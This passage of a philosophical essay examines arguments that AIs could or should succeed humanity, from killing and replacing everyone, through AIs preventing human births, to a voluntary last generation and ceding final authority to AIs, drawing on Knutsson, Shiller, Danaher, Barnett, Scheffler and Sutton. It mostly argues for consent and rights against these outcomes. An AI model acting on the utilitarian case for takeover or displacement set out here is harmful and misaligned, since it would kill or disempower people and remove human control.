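2. Someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, and this would make the total greater, perhaps only slightly.
3. Nothing else that this person could do would lead to a greater total.
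4. Therefore traditional utilitarianism implies that killing and replacing everyone would be right.
5. This is at least as hard to accept as what negative utilitarianism implies.
6. Therefore the objection about killing everyone is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism.

Knutsson calls this case Suboptimal Earth and leaves the premise about other options implicit. In a variant, Suboptimal Paradise, the people already live without suffering, so nobody can defend killing them as an act of mercy.

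Knutsson compares negative utilitarianism with traditional utilitarianism, and does not recommend replacing anyone. He finds negative utilitarianism more appealing, and argues that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Killing people to create happier ones seems much harder to justify. A traditional utilitarian can answer that failing to create trillions of happy lives would be a far greater loss than 8 billion deaths, but this only restates the theory the example is meant to test.

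Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion. The closest example Knutsson finds is Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has written that humans should step down in favour of beings who can live far better lives. Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". But Knutsson knows of no passage in which Tännsjö defends killing everyone to bring this about. Tännsjö may mean a gradual and peaceful replacement, and he describes leaving the world to others once he is "old and tired", which is much closer to succession than to TAKEOVER.

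### How utilitarians can reply

Most utilitarians would rather show that their theory does not recommend the killing. They can point out that an attempt to kill everyone would provoke fierce resistance, could easily fail and might produce machines that suffer. Knutsson agrees that, for a traditional utilitarian, a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best. Utilitarians can also argue, as R. M. Hare did, that people generally do more good by following firm rules against killing than by calculating the consequences each time.

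These are good practical reasons, but they depend on circumstances. An AI that had already won control would have little reason to fear resistance. Knutsson answers the argument for firm rules by saying that the killing would still be right by utilitarian standards if it produced the best result, even if a person with good habits would never do it. He also doubts that the same habits are best for everyone, since a utilitarian might want some powerful leaders to calculate the consequences when the stakes are enormous.

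Uncertainty about whether AIs have experiences is another reason for caution. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) write that we do not know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it. If the 100 billion AIs feel nothing, then on a view that counts only experiences, the killing destroys 320 billion good years and adds none.

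Someone who multiplies value by probability could still favor the killing while doubting that the AIs are conscious. With the numbers above, even a 4% chance that they are conscious gives them an expected 400 billion years of good life, which is more than the killing destroys. Uncertainty is a strong reason against the killing because death is irreversible, whereas people can build more AIs later, once they understand consciousness better.

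Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also apply this kind of arithmetic to insects, of which there are about ten billion billion. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they count for as much as ten trillion people, over a thousand times the number now alive. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave readers to decide whether to put insects first or to reject the moral principles that lead to that conclusion. A successionist who counts AIs in this way needs to explain why insects do not already come before both humans and AIs.

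The most direct reply is that the AIs could leave living people alone and settle elsewhere, so nobody has to choose. This contradicts Knutsson's premise that no other available act would do better. Eight billion people need only one planet, and there are billions of galaxies, so leaving Earth to them would deprive the AIs of only a tiny share of what they could have.

But a strict utilitarian compares amounts, however small a share of the whole they are. The living are safe only if the resources they use would support fewer than 320 billion years of equally good AI life. If AIs needed far fewer resources than humans, Earth might support far more than that, and the calculation would again favour killing. The total view can therefore favour sparing people when this would forgo little AI life, but it cannot guarantee their protection regardless of how much would be forgone. A constraint against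 killing can come much closer to that guarantee.

### Barnett on forcible replacement

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and supports developing it faster, comes close to the argument from numbers but does not accept its violent conclusion. He rejects the common view that human extinction caused by AI would be "astronomically" bad. On that view, human extinction would end any chance of an advanced civilisation spreading through the universe, a loss so large that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost everything else. Barnett argues that this reasoning applies to an asteroid that destroys all complex life, but not to AIs that could build a valuable civilisation of their own.

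David Mathers challenged Barnett about this in February 2025 on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of Barnett's short posts. Mathers thought it reasonable to care about humans harming human-like AIs as much as about AIs harming humans. But he worried that Barnett sometimes seemed to suggest that human extinction might be acceptable if it led to more well-being. Mathers called this "a sort of Nazi-style view on which genocide is fine" as long as the replacements are better at generating well-being, or sufficiently numerous. He granted that classical utilitarianism may well imply this, and took that as a reason to reject the theory. He did not think Barnett meant to endorse that view.

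Barnett answered that he did not regard human extinction as anything close to fine. He wrote that the deaths of all 8 billion people would be horrifying, and that he did not want anyone, including himself, to be forcibly replaced by an AI. He claimed only that if a valuable AI civilisation followed, the catastrophe would be "still incredibly awful, but not on a cosmic scale". This distinction affects how much people should sacrifice to avoid the risk, including the lives that might be lost to slower medical progress.

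Barnett's reply answers the charge that he would welcome the killing, but it does not explain why enough AI happiness could not outweigh something "incredibly awful". The total view does not explain this by itself, but Barnett does not rely only on that view. He says he chooses to give people now alive substantial, though not overwhelming, weight, and that he values those individuals rather than the human species as such. He also wants AIs to have legal rights and to live peacefully with humans, under laws that restrain any human or AI who threatens violence.

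Lukas Gloor, another participant in the discussion, suggested that killing people who want to live frustrates goals that somebody already has, which seems worse than frustrating the goals of beings who might never exist. This reason fits Barnett's sympathy for preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied desires. It is also close to Singer's reason for thinking that people are not replaceable, and it has the same weakness if there are enough newcomers. Barnett's laws against violence would protect people more reliably if they applied regardless of the numbers and someone could still enforce them against the AIs.

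## A last human generation with artificial heirs

LAST GENERATION involves no killing, so an objector cannot appeal to the right to life or to the years that murder takes from its victim. Many people would still dislike humanity choosing to die out and leave the world to AIs. Some would worry about the process of going extinct, as the last people grow old with nobody younger around them. Others would mind that no humans are left, however gently that came about.

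If only the process matters, there is little to object to when the last people chose freely and lived well. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds a view of this kind. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four complaints about human extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or early death to living people, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, which living people can make on their own behalf.

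The philosopher Johann Frick also denies that extinction is wrong on the grounds that it keeps potential people from being born. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to both philosophers that merely possible people might have a claim to exist. But if possible humans have such a claim, possible AIs may have one too, so the reply gives no reason to fill the future with humans in particular.

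The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had a similar difficulty. He called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because of the happiness it would prevent. That reason applies to a last generation that leaves an empty planet, but not to one that leaves the planet to AIs who are happier than humans would have been.

*On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) argues that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. Lenman links the wish for successors to the ordinary desire to have children and so leave behind something one values, and he thinks this wish can be outweighed if the children would suffer badly. His argument removes one reason for delaying extinction but does not recommend it.

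### Shiller's argument for peaceful replacement

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that humanity should bring about its own end. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we want, including consciousness, happiness and the ability to form relationships.
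2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out typical human troubles, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
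5. A gradual and peaceful replacement would cost living people comparatively little.
6. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should engineer human extinction and devote the resources to them. This is the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller rules out forcing people to accept replacement by artificial successors, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. An artificial generation could follow a human one, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. Anyone who wants natural children may have them. The last humans would have the company of one another and of their artificial progeny. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

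Letting people have children makes the plan more humane but much less likely to work. If 99% of 8 billion people had no children, while the other 80 million had three per couple and their descendants did the same, each generation would be 50% larger than the one before. After twelve generations, or about 340 years, a generation would number more than 10 billion. Shiller's thesis therefore describes what would be good if almost everyone agreed to it. Whether most of a generation can agree on behalf of the rest is a question about consent.

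### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller's argument for his fourth premise starts with a choice between two energy policies. One leads to a future population whose lives are worth 40 on some scale, and the other to a different population whose lives are worth 70. The choice makes nobody worse off, because it changes who exists, as in Parfit's case of the woman who would not wait three months to conceive. Yet most of us think it would be wrong to choose the worse future just to make ourselves a little richer. Shiller calls the rule behind this judgement the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.

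The rule must therefore forbid choosing a future with less well-being when a better one is available, rather than making particular people worse off. But then it should not matter whether we see 40 as a decline from 70 or 70 as an improvement on 40. Shiller argues that if we may not choose 40 for a small gain, we should accept a small sacrifice to get 70.

He adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects does some good and some harm, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

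One objection is that the future already has a course, and that we must not make it worse but need not make it better. Shiller answers that there is no such course when everything depends on what we choose. This is a good answer for an energy policy that a government has to set one way or the other, but it is less convincing for having children, which people in every generation have done without first deciding that humanity ought to continue.

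Shiller also compares his view with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life of those they could have. Shiller thinks this principle seems to favour artificial children if they would have better lives than biological ones. But the principle applies only to a choice among the parents' own possible children. A couple might learn that if they stayed childless and gave their savings to their neighbours, the neighbours would have an extra child who would be happier than theirs. Few people think the couple ought to do this, so Savulescu's principle supports replacement only for someone who already thinks of AIs as their own children.

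### Whether the other premises hold

Shiller admits that people can reasonably doubt whether artificial minds are possible, and even more reasonably doubt whether we could ever know we had made one. He warns that sceptics who rely on this doubt may have to reconsider if the science of consciousness improves.

The premise about human troubles is in tension with the argument that AIs are our descendants. Moravec and Hanson call AIs our heirs because they take on human culture, but that culture includes cruelty and prejudice. Designers may find it hard to pass on humor and friendship without these, and the more they leave out, the less the AIs will inherit from us.

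Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make life better, since a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them. Evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and nobody thinks they are lucky to be susceptible to cancer.

Another objection is that medicine and genetics could improve humans instead. Shiller expects building good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that evolved under other pressures. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, so the same resources would support fewer humans than artificial heirs.

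This makes the third premise important, but it is open to doubt. Shiller writes about the resources of one planet, and AIs might settle elsewhere, as in the reply to Knutsson. If there is room for both humans and AIs, the Future Beneficence Principle supports creating happy AIs but gives humans only a weak reason to stop having children.

To those who value humanity for the diversity it adds, Shiller replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities if the species is worth preserving. That concession would mean a very large reduction in human numbers rather than extinction. These communities could last indefinitely, so their inhabitants would not be a last generation, though humans would no longer be in charge.

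Some philosophers think that humanity has a value of its own, beyond the well-being of the people in it. James Fanciullo objects in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) that this value will sometimes conflict with the welfare of future lives, so someone who believes in it may have to prefer a future in which lives go worse. Shiller's choice is one such conflict. Defenders of humanity's special value can accept worse lives, but they should be able to say how much worse would be too much.

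### What the last people would lose

The fifth premise is that living people would lose little. Even if nobody died early or had to give up wanted children, growing old in a world without young people would be hard. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, notes that the youngest people would eventually have no economy to supply them and nobody to look after them. Expecting this, they might be less willing to support their elders, who might then do less for them, so everyone alive would be affected.

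A slow decline would be easier to live through because there would always be some younger people. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and ten generations, or about 280 years, would reduce the population from 8 billion to about 8 million. Even David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks being born is always a harm, allows that creating some new people might be justifiable to spare the last ones from misery.

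In LAST GENERATION, AIs could do the nursing and grow the food. Scheffler considered using "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" and thought they would do nothing to solve the main problem.

Scheffler first asks you to imagine that you will live a normal life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks you would be deeply dismayed, even though you would not be there to see it. Part of the reason is that people you love would die. To exclude this, he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone in the novel can live out a normal lifespan, yet apathy and despair have spread almost everywhere.

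Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's death. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and there would soon be no patients. Novelists would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. Scheffler suspects that even reading, good food and sex might become less rewarding, though he is less sure about these. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever and friendship to remain important.

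Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and nobody treats this as a crisis. But it would be a catastrophe if no new people were going to replace them. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival does.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that the novel combines two losses, since the present generation dies and no future generation follows. The catastrophe may lie in the combination, in which case the story cannot show which loss people mind more. Hiller recommends that philosophers work with social scientists to find out. The objection weakens Scheffler's claim about our own survival more than his claim that an ending would distress people.

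Hanson doubts the distress would be so great. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he compares the infertile world to living on a Mars colony and watching an asteroid wipe out the other 99% of humanity. He would be very sad, but he expects people would carry on, and might even take their lives more seriously because they were the last. Callard says the thought panics her more than the thought of her own death does. She finds James's picture believable because knowing that there will be no more people is unlike a flood or an invasion, which can bring neighbours together.

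The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has run the experiment. LAST GENERATION also differs from the novel because its people choose to have no children, and people usually bear a loss better if they chose it. But a woman who is content to be childless today lives among other people's children, who will read her books and use the bridges she built. If everybody else makes the same choice, she loses these successors too, and she may never have wanted that.

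She might still have a good life. Even if some activities lost their point, enough worthwhile ones could remain to fill a lifetime, and she could regret the end of humanity without being worse off overall. Shiller needs something like this to be true of most people, because his principle calls for sacrifices only when they are comparatively small.

### Whether AI heirs would be enough

Scheffler's world has no successors, but in a footnote he asks whether it would help if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared as humans died out. He thinks it might provide "some consolation", depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that we would find it as good as the survival of our own species. People want what he calls a personalised relation to the future, in which people or groups they belong with are there, and he doubts that a new species would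 give them this.

AIs are better placed as heirs than a species that suddenly appears, since people would have made and taught them. They could keep some activities on Scheffler's list worthwhile, but not others.

| Activity | If nobody comes after us | If AIs come after us |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a cure for cancer | Loses most of its point | Still loses most of its point, since AIs do not get cancer |
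| Writing novels or doing mathematics | No future audience | An audience, if the AIs are interested |
| Keeping up a religion or a cuisine | Ends with the last members | Continues if the AIs take it up, which is hard to imagine for a cuisine |
| Working for the future of a nation | Fails | Depends on whether AIs can belong to the nation |
| Relieving the pain of living people | As important as before | As important as before |

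*Unfinished Business*, a paper on an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, examines another reason to regret an early extinction: humanity would leave important projects incomplete. AIs could presumably finish a theory of physics, but people may want to do the work themselves, as Marta might with the history of her valley.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that AIs could fill the gap completely, and perhaps better than human children. He accepts Scheffler's claim that our lives get much of their meaning from the lives that will follow. But he thinks what matters about those lives is their resemblance to ours in values, projects and ways of thinking, not shared genes. The infertility story gives him some support, because people in it mourn for strangers who would never have been their biological children.

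Danaher imagines heirs like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. They would care about knowledge, art and the relief of suffering. Their abilities would be at most slightly beyond the human range, because beings too different from us might lose interest in our projects. They would also be sturdier than we are, so they could survive long journeys through space and carry on human projects after the Earth has become uninhabitable. No woman would have to bear the burdens of pregnancy to create them.

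Danaher thinks the sturdiness of artificial heirs helps with a criticism that the philosopher Mark Johnston made in the *Boston Review*, in his review of Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife*. Johnston argued that if each generation needs a later one to give its life meaning, humanity is like a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors get their returns from later ones and the last investors lose everything. Danaher is not sure the criticism succeeds, but heirs that might last until the end of the universe would at least postpone the problem.

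Danaher adapts Scheffler's asteroid story to test whether people would accept such heirs. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a disaster will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects you to feel much the same dismay as in the original, and concludes that we can be equally invested in an artificial future.

The test does not establish Danaher's claim that artificial heirs are just as good as human ones. A childless man might be horrified to hear that his nephews will all die young, even if he would rather have had children of his own. A better test would be to tell people that every child born from now on will be artificial, and that these children will thrive. If people felt no loss, Danaher would be right. If they were sad but not in despair, Scheffler's "some consolation" would be closer to the truth.

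Danaher does not recommend LAST GENERATION. He writes that he is not asking anyone to end biological reproduction, and that it could continue alongside the creation of artificial offspring. His argument gives a reason to keep both, because someone who wants the chain of generations to continue is safer with two chains than with one. Danaher's argument also concerns what artificial offspring would do for people alive now, whereas Shiller's concerns how well the offspring themselves would live.

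In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They propose artificial successors as a fallback in case this fails, for instance because of runaway climate change or a pandemic. In their proposal, humanoid robots would learn our most important characteristics by imitating us, and an algorithm might choose which characteristics to pass on. They seem to allow that these robots might not be conscious.

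The philosopher Alexandre Erler questions the value of such heirs in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper. He thinks few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they played chess or the piano brilliantly. He then imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games better than any human, each advancing its own field of science or culture with no conscious being to notice. He doubts that such a world would contain much of value. Erler finds the case for artificial successors much stronger if they are conscious.

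Danaher replies to this worry that we can never observe anyone else's experiences. We infer that other people are conscious from how they behave, and he says we should judge artificial offspring the same way. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came to have them in the same way. An AI that learned to talk by imitating human writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any, so its words are weaker evidence of feelings than a child's.

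Dying out is as irreversible as being killed, so a last generation could not correct a mistake about whether its heirs were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça's proposed fallback avoids this problem because it would begin only when humanity was ending anyway, and unconscious heirs would then be no worse than none.

Whether LAST GENERATION counts as extinction is open to dispute. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we ought to prevent depends on what we mean by "humanity", which depends on what we value about human beings. Someone who values reason and moral choice might say that humanity continues in AIs that have both, but for someone who values the human species itself, humanity has ended, however admirable the AIs are.

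### When the successors prevent the births

In 2025, a critic of successionism proposed a comparison that helps with BARRED BIRTHS, in which the AIs prevent people from having the children they want. Humans evolved from apes over millions of years, and hardly anyone regrets this on the apes' behalf. The critic contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees keep llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Intelligent and decent beings end up in charge in both cases, but the critic accepts only the first.

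The critic would accept even very large changes in humanity if they were extremely gradual, if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the one after, and if there were no moment at which one group replaced another. Each generation must also matter for its own sake, as parents value their children whether or not they expect grandchildren. The critic might even accept a much faster version, in which a computer simulated a family and all its descendants, provided that the simulated people really lived their lives.

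Real evolution does not quite meet these conditions, since apes never considered whether to endorse their offspring. Endorsement at each step also does not guarantee that the first and last generations would approve of each other. Hanson says on the podcast with Callard that our distant ancestors would be horrified by our attitudes to religion, family and war, and that our descendants will probably horrify us. People tend to accept the changes that produced them more readily than future changes that would make their descendants different from them.

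The story about the llamas also changes two things at once. The new rulers belong to a different line of descent, and they sterilise the old ones. Two further stories separate these differences:

- The chimpanzees admire the llamas, decide to have no young and die of old age. This is LAST GENERATION with fur.
- The chimpanzees' own brilliant grandchildren sterilise every other chimpanzee.

Most people would probably condemn the grandchildren, even though they are family, and find the voluntary ending strange or sad but not wicked. If so, the sterilisation is most of what is wrong in the original story. The critic would still object to the voluntary ending, and openly says the reason is a preference for one's own kind.

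Moravec and Hanson could add that llamas are a poor stand-in for AIs, because the chimpanzees taught the llamas nothing, whereas humans teach AIs. But closer kinship would not excuse the AIs, just as it does not excuse the grandchildren.

Shiller would call the preference for one's own kind a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The critic concedes that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to defend, but does not think the preference needs one. Parents who rescue their own child from a fire first are not claiming that this child is worth more than the others, and they expect their neighbours to understand the preference even if they don't share it.

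In the online discussion that followed, one commenter replied that a preference is not worth keeping just because it is inborn, since people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and many work hard to overcome it. Another answered that some inborn urges undermine the other things we want, while others can be kept without doing so. The first commenter thought that favouring humans did undermine other things we want, because a world reserved for humans might leave no room for many happy AIs.

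A racist can also say that he merely prefers his own kind, so the comparison with families does not justify every way of acting on a preference for humans. Parents may spend their savings on their own children, but they may not stop other people from having children. By this standard, people may go on having human children in a world they share with AIs, even if AI children would be happier. Banning happy AIs from the whole galaxy just to keep it human would be harder to justify.

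The people in BARRED BIRTHS can complain without any such preference, because they are asking the AIs only to let them have human children, not to agree that human children are better. Shiller sides with them, since he rejects force and suggests that people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have. But his Future Beneficence Principle does not guarantee this protection. Under that principle, enough happy artificial beings could outweigh the grief of everyone who wanted a child, so, as with killing, only a separate right can reliably rule out what the AIs do.

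Humans might also prevent births. Another commenter thought it plausible that most humans, after reflection, would see having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because the child would suffer more than necessary. A human majority might then ban it. Would-be parents would lose as much as they do in BARRED BIRTHS.

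## Consent to being succeeded

Nobody asks older people whether they consent to being succeeded by younger ones. Parents choose to have children, but a childless woman of sixty never agreed to the children at the local school, who will outvote her, change her town and outlive her. She has no veto over them, and hardly anyone thinks she should. So if AI succession is wrong simply because people have not agreed to it, FAMILY seems to be wrong too.

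One answer is that other people's children take nothing that belongs to the person they succeed. She has a right to her life, her house and her vote, but not to a vote that always carries the same weight or a town that stays as it is. Couples do not need a stranger's permission to have a baby. If they did, any one person could stop everyone else from having children, which would be a much greater imposition than being outlived.

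She also benefits from the arrangement, first as a newcomer and later as someone who relies on the young. This makes the burdens mutual, but it cannot justify every burden, just as using hospitals all her life would not oblige a woman to give one of them a kidney.

People need consent to take or use what belongs to someone else, so a surgeon needs it but a new neighbour does not. Many things, however, belong to people jointly, such as a country's laws. If changing a law required everyone's agreement, laws would almost never change, so people usually accept a fair vote instead.

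### Four things people call consent

Individual consent means that each person agrees on their own behalf. It protects dissenters best, because nobody else can agree for them. But it is unworkable for shared decisions, since among 8 billion people somebody will always refuse.

Majority consent lets a group act even when some members object. The losers have reason to accept the result if they had an equal say, keep their basic rights and can try again later, which they can't do if the majority votes to abolish voting.

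Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they may not use it to overrule a conscious one who refuses. Similarly, a man may not drive off in his neighbour's car while she is telling him to stop, even if she would have lent it to him had he explained why he needed it.

Successionists may appeal to hypothetical consent by arguing that people would welcome AI heirs if they understood how good the heirs' lives would be. One participant in an online debate imagined people who find a future AI so wise and compassionate that they prefer it to any children they might have. The participant suggested that anyone who expects to hold that view in fifty years might as well adopt it now. But people may be wrong about what they will come to believe, and waiting is the best way to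 find out.

Acquiescence is going along with something because it seems bound to happen. People in AI companies and governments often say that if they do not build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), their rivals will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that even a selfish country may do better under a moratorium if losing control of AI would be harmful enough.

Suppose, for example, that two countries could each build superintelligence. A country gains 10 if it beats the other and loses 10 if it is beaten. If only one builds, there is a 20% chance that both countries lose everything to an AI nobody controls. If both build, that chance is 40%, and if that doesn't happen, each is equally likely to win.

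- If losing control costs each country 20, building is the better choice whatever the other does. Both therefore build, and each can expect to lose 8, although both would have lost nothing by holding back.
- If losing control costs each country 60, holding back is better whatever the other does.

When the cost is 20, a government that tells its citizens it has no choice but to race may be right, as long as it can't make a deal with its rival. But the citizens have agreed to race only if the other side races. They would prefer that both sides stop, so their going along with the race isn't evidence that they want what it produces.

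### A dissenting minority in the five cases

Suppose that nine people in ten favour a change and one in ten objects. Worldwide, that would be 800 million objectors.

| Case | What an objector loses | Whose agreement the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| FAMILY | Some influence, as new voters arrive | Nobody's, beyond the parents' |
| LAST GENERATION | Younger company and a human future | Each person's, about their own children |
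| PENSION | A share in the final say | A majority's, if people can take the authority back; if not, a majority's is not enough |
| BARRED BIRTHS | Children she wanted | Her own |
| TAKEOVER | Her life, or what she owns | Her own, though a majority may tax her fairly |

In LAST GENERATION, an objector can still have children, as Shiller's plan allows, but her children will find few others to play with or marry. She has lost a great deal, but nobody has wronged her, because the others each decided only about their own family. A village shopkeeper is in a similar position when all the young people move to the city.

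People may leave their own savings to anyone they like, including AIs. But the majority would wrong those who object if it also left the government to AIs, because the state belongs to the objectors too, and their children will have to live under it.

In PENSION, a majority may let AIs set interest rates or run the railways, as it now lets central bankers and engineers, provided a later majority can dismiss them. If the majority gives up final authority permanently, the objectors lose the chance to win next time, which was much of their reason for accepting defeat. Even a unanimous vote would bind only the people who took part in it. About 130 million babies are born each year, so within two decades more than two billion people would be living under a decision they had never been asked about. A fair version of PENSION would have to keep asking people for their consent, and the AIs would have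 to accept a refusal.

In BARRED BIRTHS, the ban needs the agreement of each would-be parent, whether AIs or a human majority impose it. In TAKEOVER, a majority vote cannot authorise AIs to kill an objector, because the majority may not kill her itself. Even if she would agree once she understood how happy the AIs were going to be, that would not authorise the killing either, because she can be asked and has said no.

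### Sutton's inevitable but voluntary succession

Richard Sutton thinks that AI will take over whether or not people agree, but also that the change should be voluntary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, asked him to explain his view. Sutton gave a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
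2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AIs, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable but could turn out well or badly. He uses "succession" for any such transfer of power, including PENSION, TAKEOVER and gentler futures.

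Sutton encouraged people to feel good about being succeeded by AI. He said humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and AI would mean they had succeeded. He also took what he called the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but Sutton said that designers who do know can change it in new ways and at new speeds.

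He then said that people can choose to call the AIs offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that the AIs "are not us" in spirit and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

Patel accepted all four steps, but did not think calling AIs offspring settled how to feel about them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He also worried that AIs could gain so much power so fast while people do not fully understand them.

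Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over events. They do not decide who controls nuclear weapons, and even citizens of a democracy often feel they do not control their government. He added that how people feel about change depends on how good they think things are now. He thinks things are "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

The remark about influence is largely true, but it does not show that people have no claim to influence. A Russian peasant in 1900 had almost no say in how the tsar governed, but this gave nobody else permission to govern without asking him. Patel used the same period to answer the point about change. A Russian who thought the tsar was ruling badly would still have wanted to know what change was being proposed before supporting the Bolshevik Revolution.

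Sutton also warned against entitlement, the feeling that things should always go humans' way because they were here first. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wishes, since people want different futures and insisting leads to conflict. He would rather people worked on their own lives and families, which they can control. But building a superintelligence also pushes the future in a particular direction, and it affects many more people than asking the builders to stop.

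Patel then compared AIs with children. Good parents do not plan for a son to become president, but they do try to give him values that would make him behave decently if he did. Patel suggested doing the same for AIs. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop parents from teaching children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton accepted teaching general principles and added one of his own, which he called very important, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

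It is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If nobody can prevent succession, then nobody can refuse it, and agreeing to it is only acquiescence. His first premise makes the problem worse, because if nobody speaks for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf.

Sutton could say that succession is inevitable but that people can still influence how it happens, just as a patient who will eventually die can still refuse an operation. On this reading, people could insist on keeping their lives, homes and children, and could help decide which powers to hand over and when. This would rule out TAKEOVER and BARRED BIRTHS. It would not let anyone keep the final say, so a person who objects to PENSION could help choose its terms but could not refuse it.

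His case for inevitability is also weaker than Patel allowed. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government, so restraint is possible without one. And the cleverest people often work for someone else. AIs might gain power as they become more capable, but how fast depends partly on what people let them own and control.

Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a 2023 talk in which Sutton took a similar line. Sutton argued that people might sometimes treat AIs more as citizens than as tools, that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that humans should not resist their rise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google replied that there are virtually no examples in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to avoid domination. According to Rifat, the speakers also agreed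 that technology has often taken unforeseen turns for the worse and that individual decisions can therefore matter. If so, people may be able to decide more than what attitude to take towards being succeeded.

### Whether an informed public would have accepted progress

Hanson offers a reason for not asking the public. In 2023 he argued that if people in the past had understood what changes were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them. About fifty years earlier, the public did get a vivid picture of a future with nuclear energy and in effect voted no. More recently it rejected the genetic engineering of humans. Hanson thinks that if change has been good on the whole, this is partly thanks to our ancestors' ignorance. He worried that chatbots had given everyone an unusually clear view of the future, and that the world might vote to stop this change, then the next one, until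 progress stopped.

Hanson may be right that many people would have voted no. A devout farmer in 1700 would not have liked to hear that most of his descendants would leave the land and many would leave the church. But to be well informed, he would also have needed to hear that nearly all their children would survive, and he might have valued that a great deal.

Hanson's examples also weaken his conclusion. People turned away from much nuclear power and from genetically engineering their children, yet progress continued in computing, medicine and most other fields. Some countries have since changed their minds about nuclear power. A mistaken refusal can do great harm, but unlike extinction, it can usually be reversed by a later generation.

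Some of Hanson's readers objected that they were not afraid of change in general. One welcomed new technologies but thought superhuman AI could well end the human race. Another noted that "all humans die" seemed an important difference between the AI takeover people fear and the cultural change Hanson expects anyway.

Even if Hanson is right about the past, his argument shows only that changes can turn out well without majority consent, not that anyone may impose a loss that requires the individual's own agreement. Most past progress also reached people through their own choices, such as buying a car or moving to a city, and those who disliked it could often avoid it.

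### What people say they want

Pollsters have asked Americans about superintelligence much more often than about succession. In the most detailed survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 US adults read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics fear.

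In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once there was agreement that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence.

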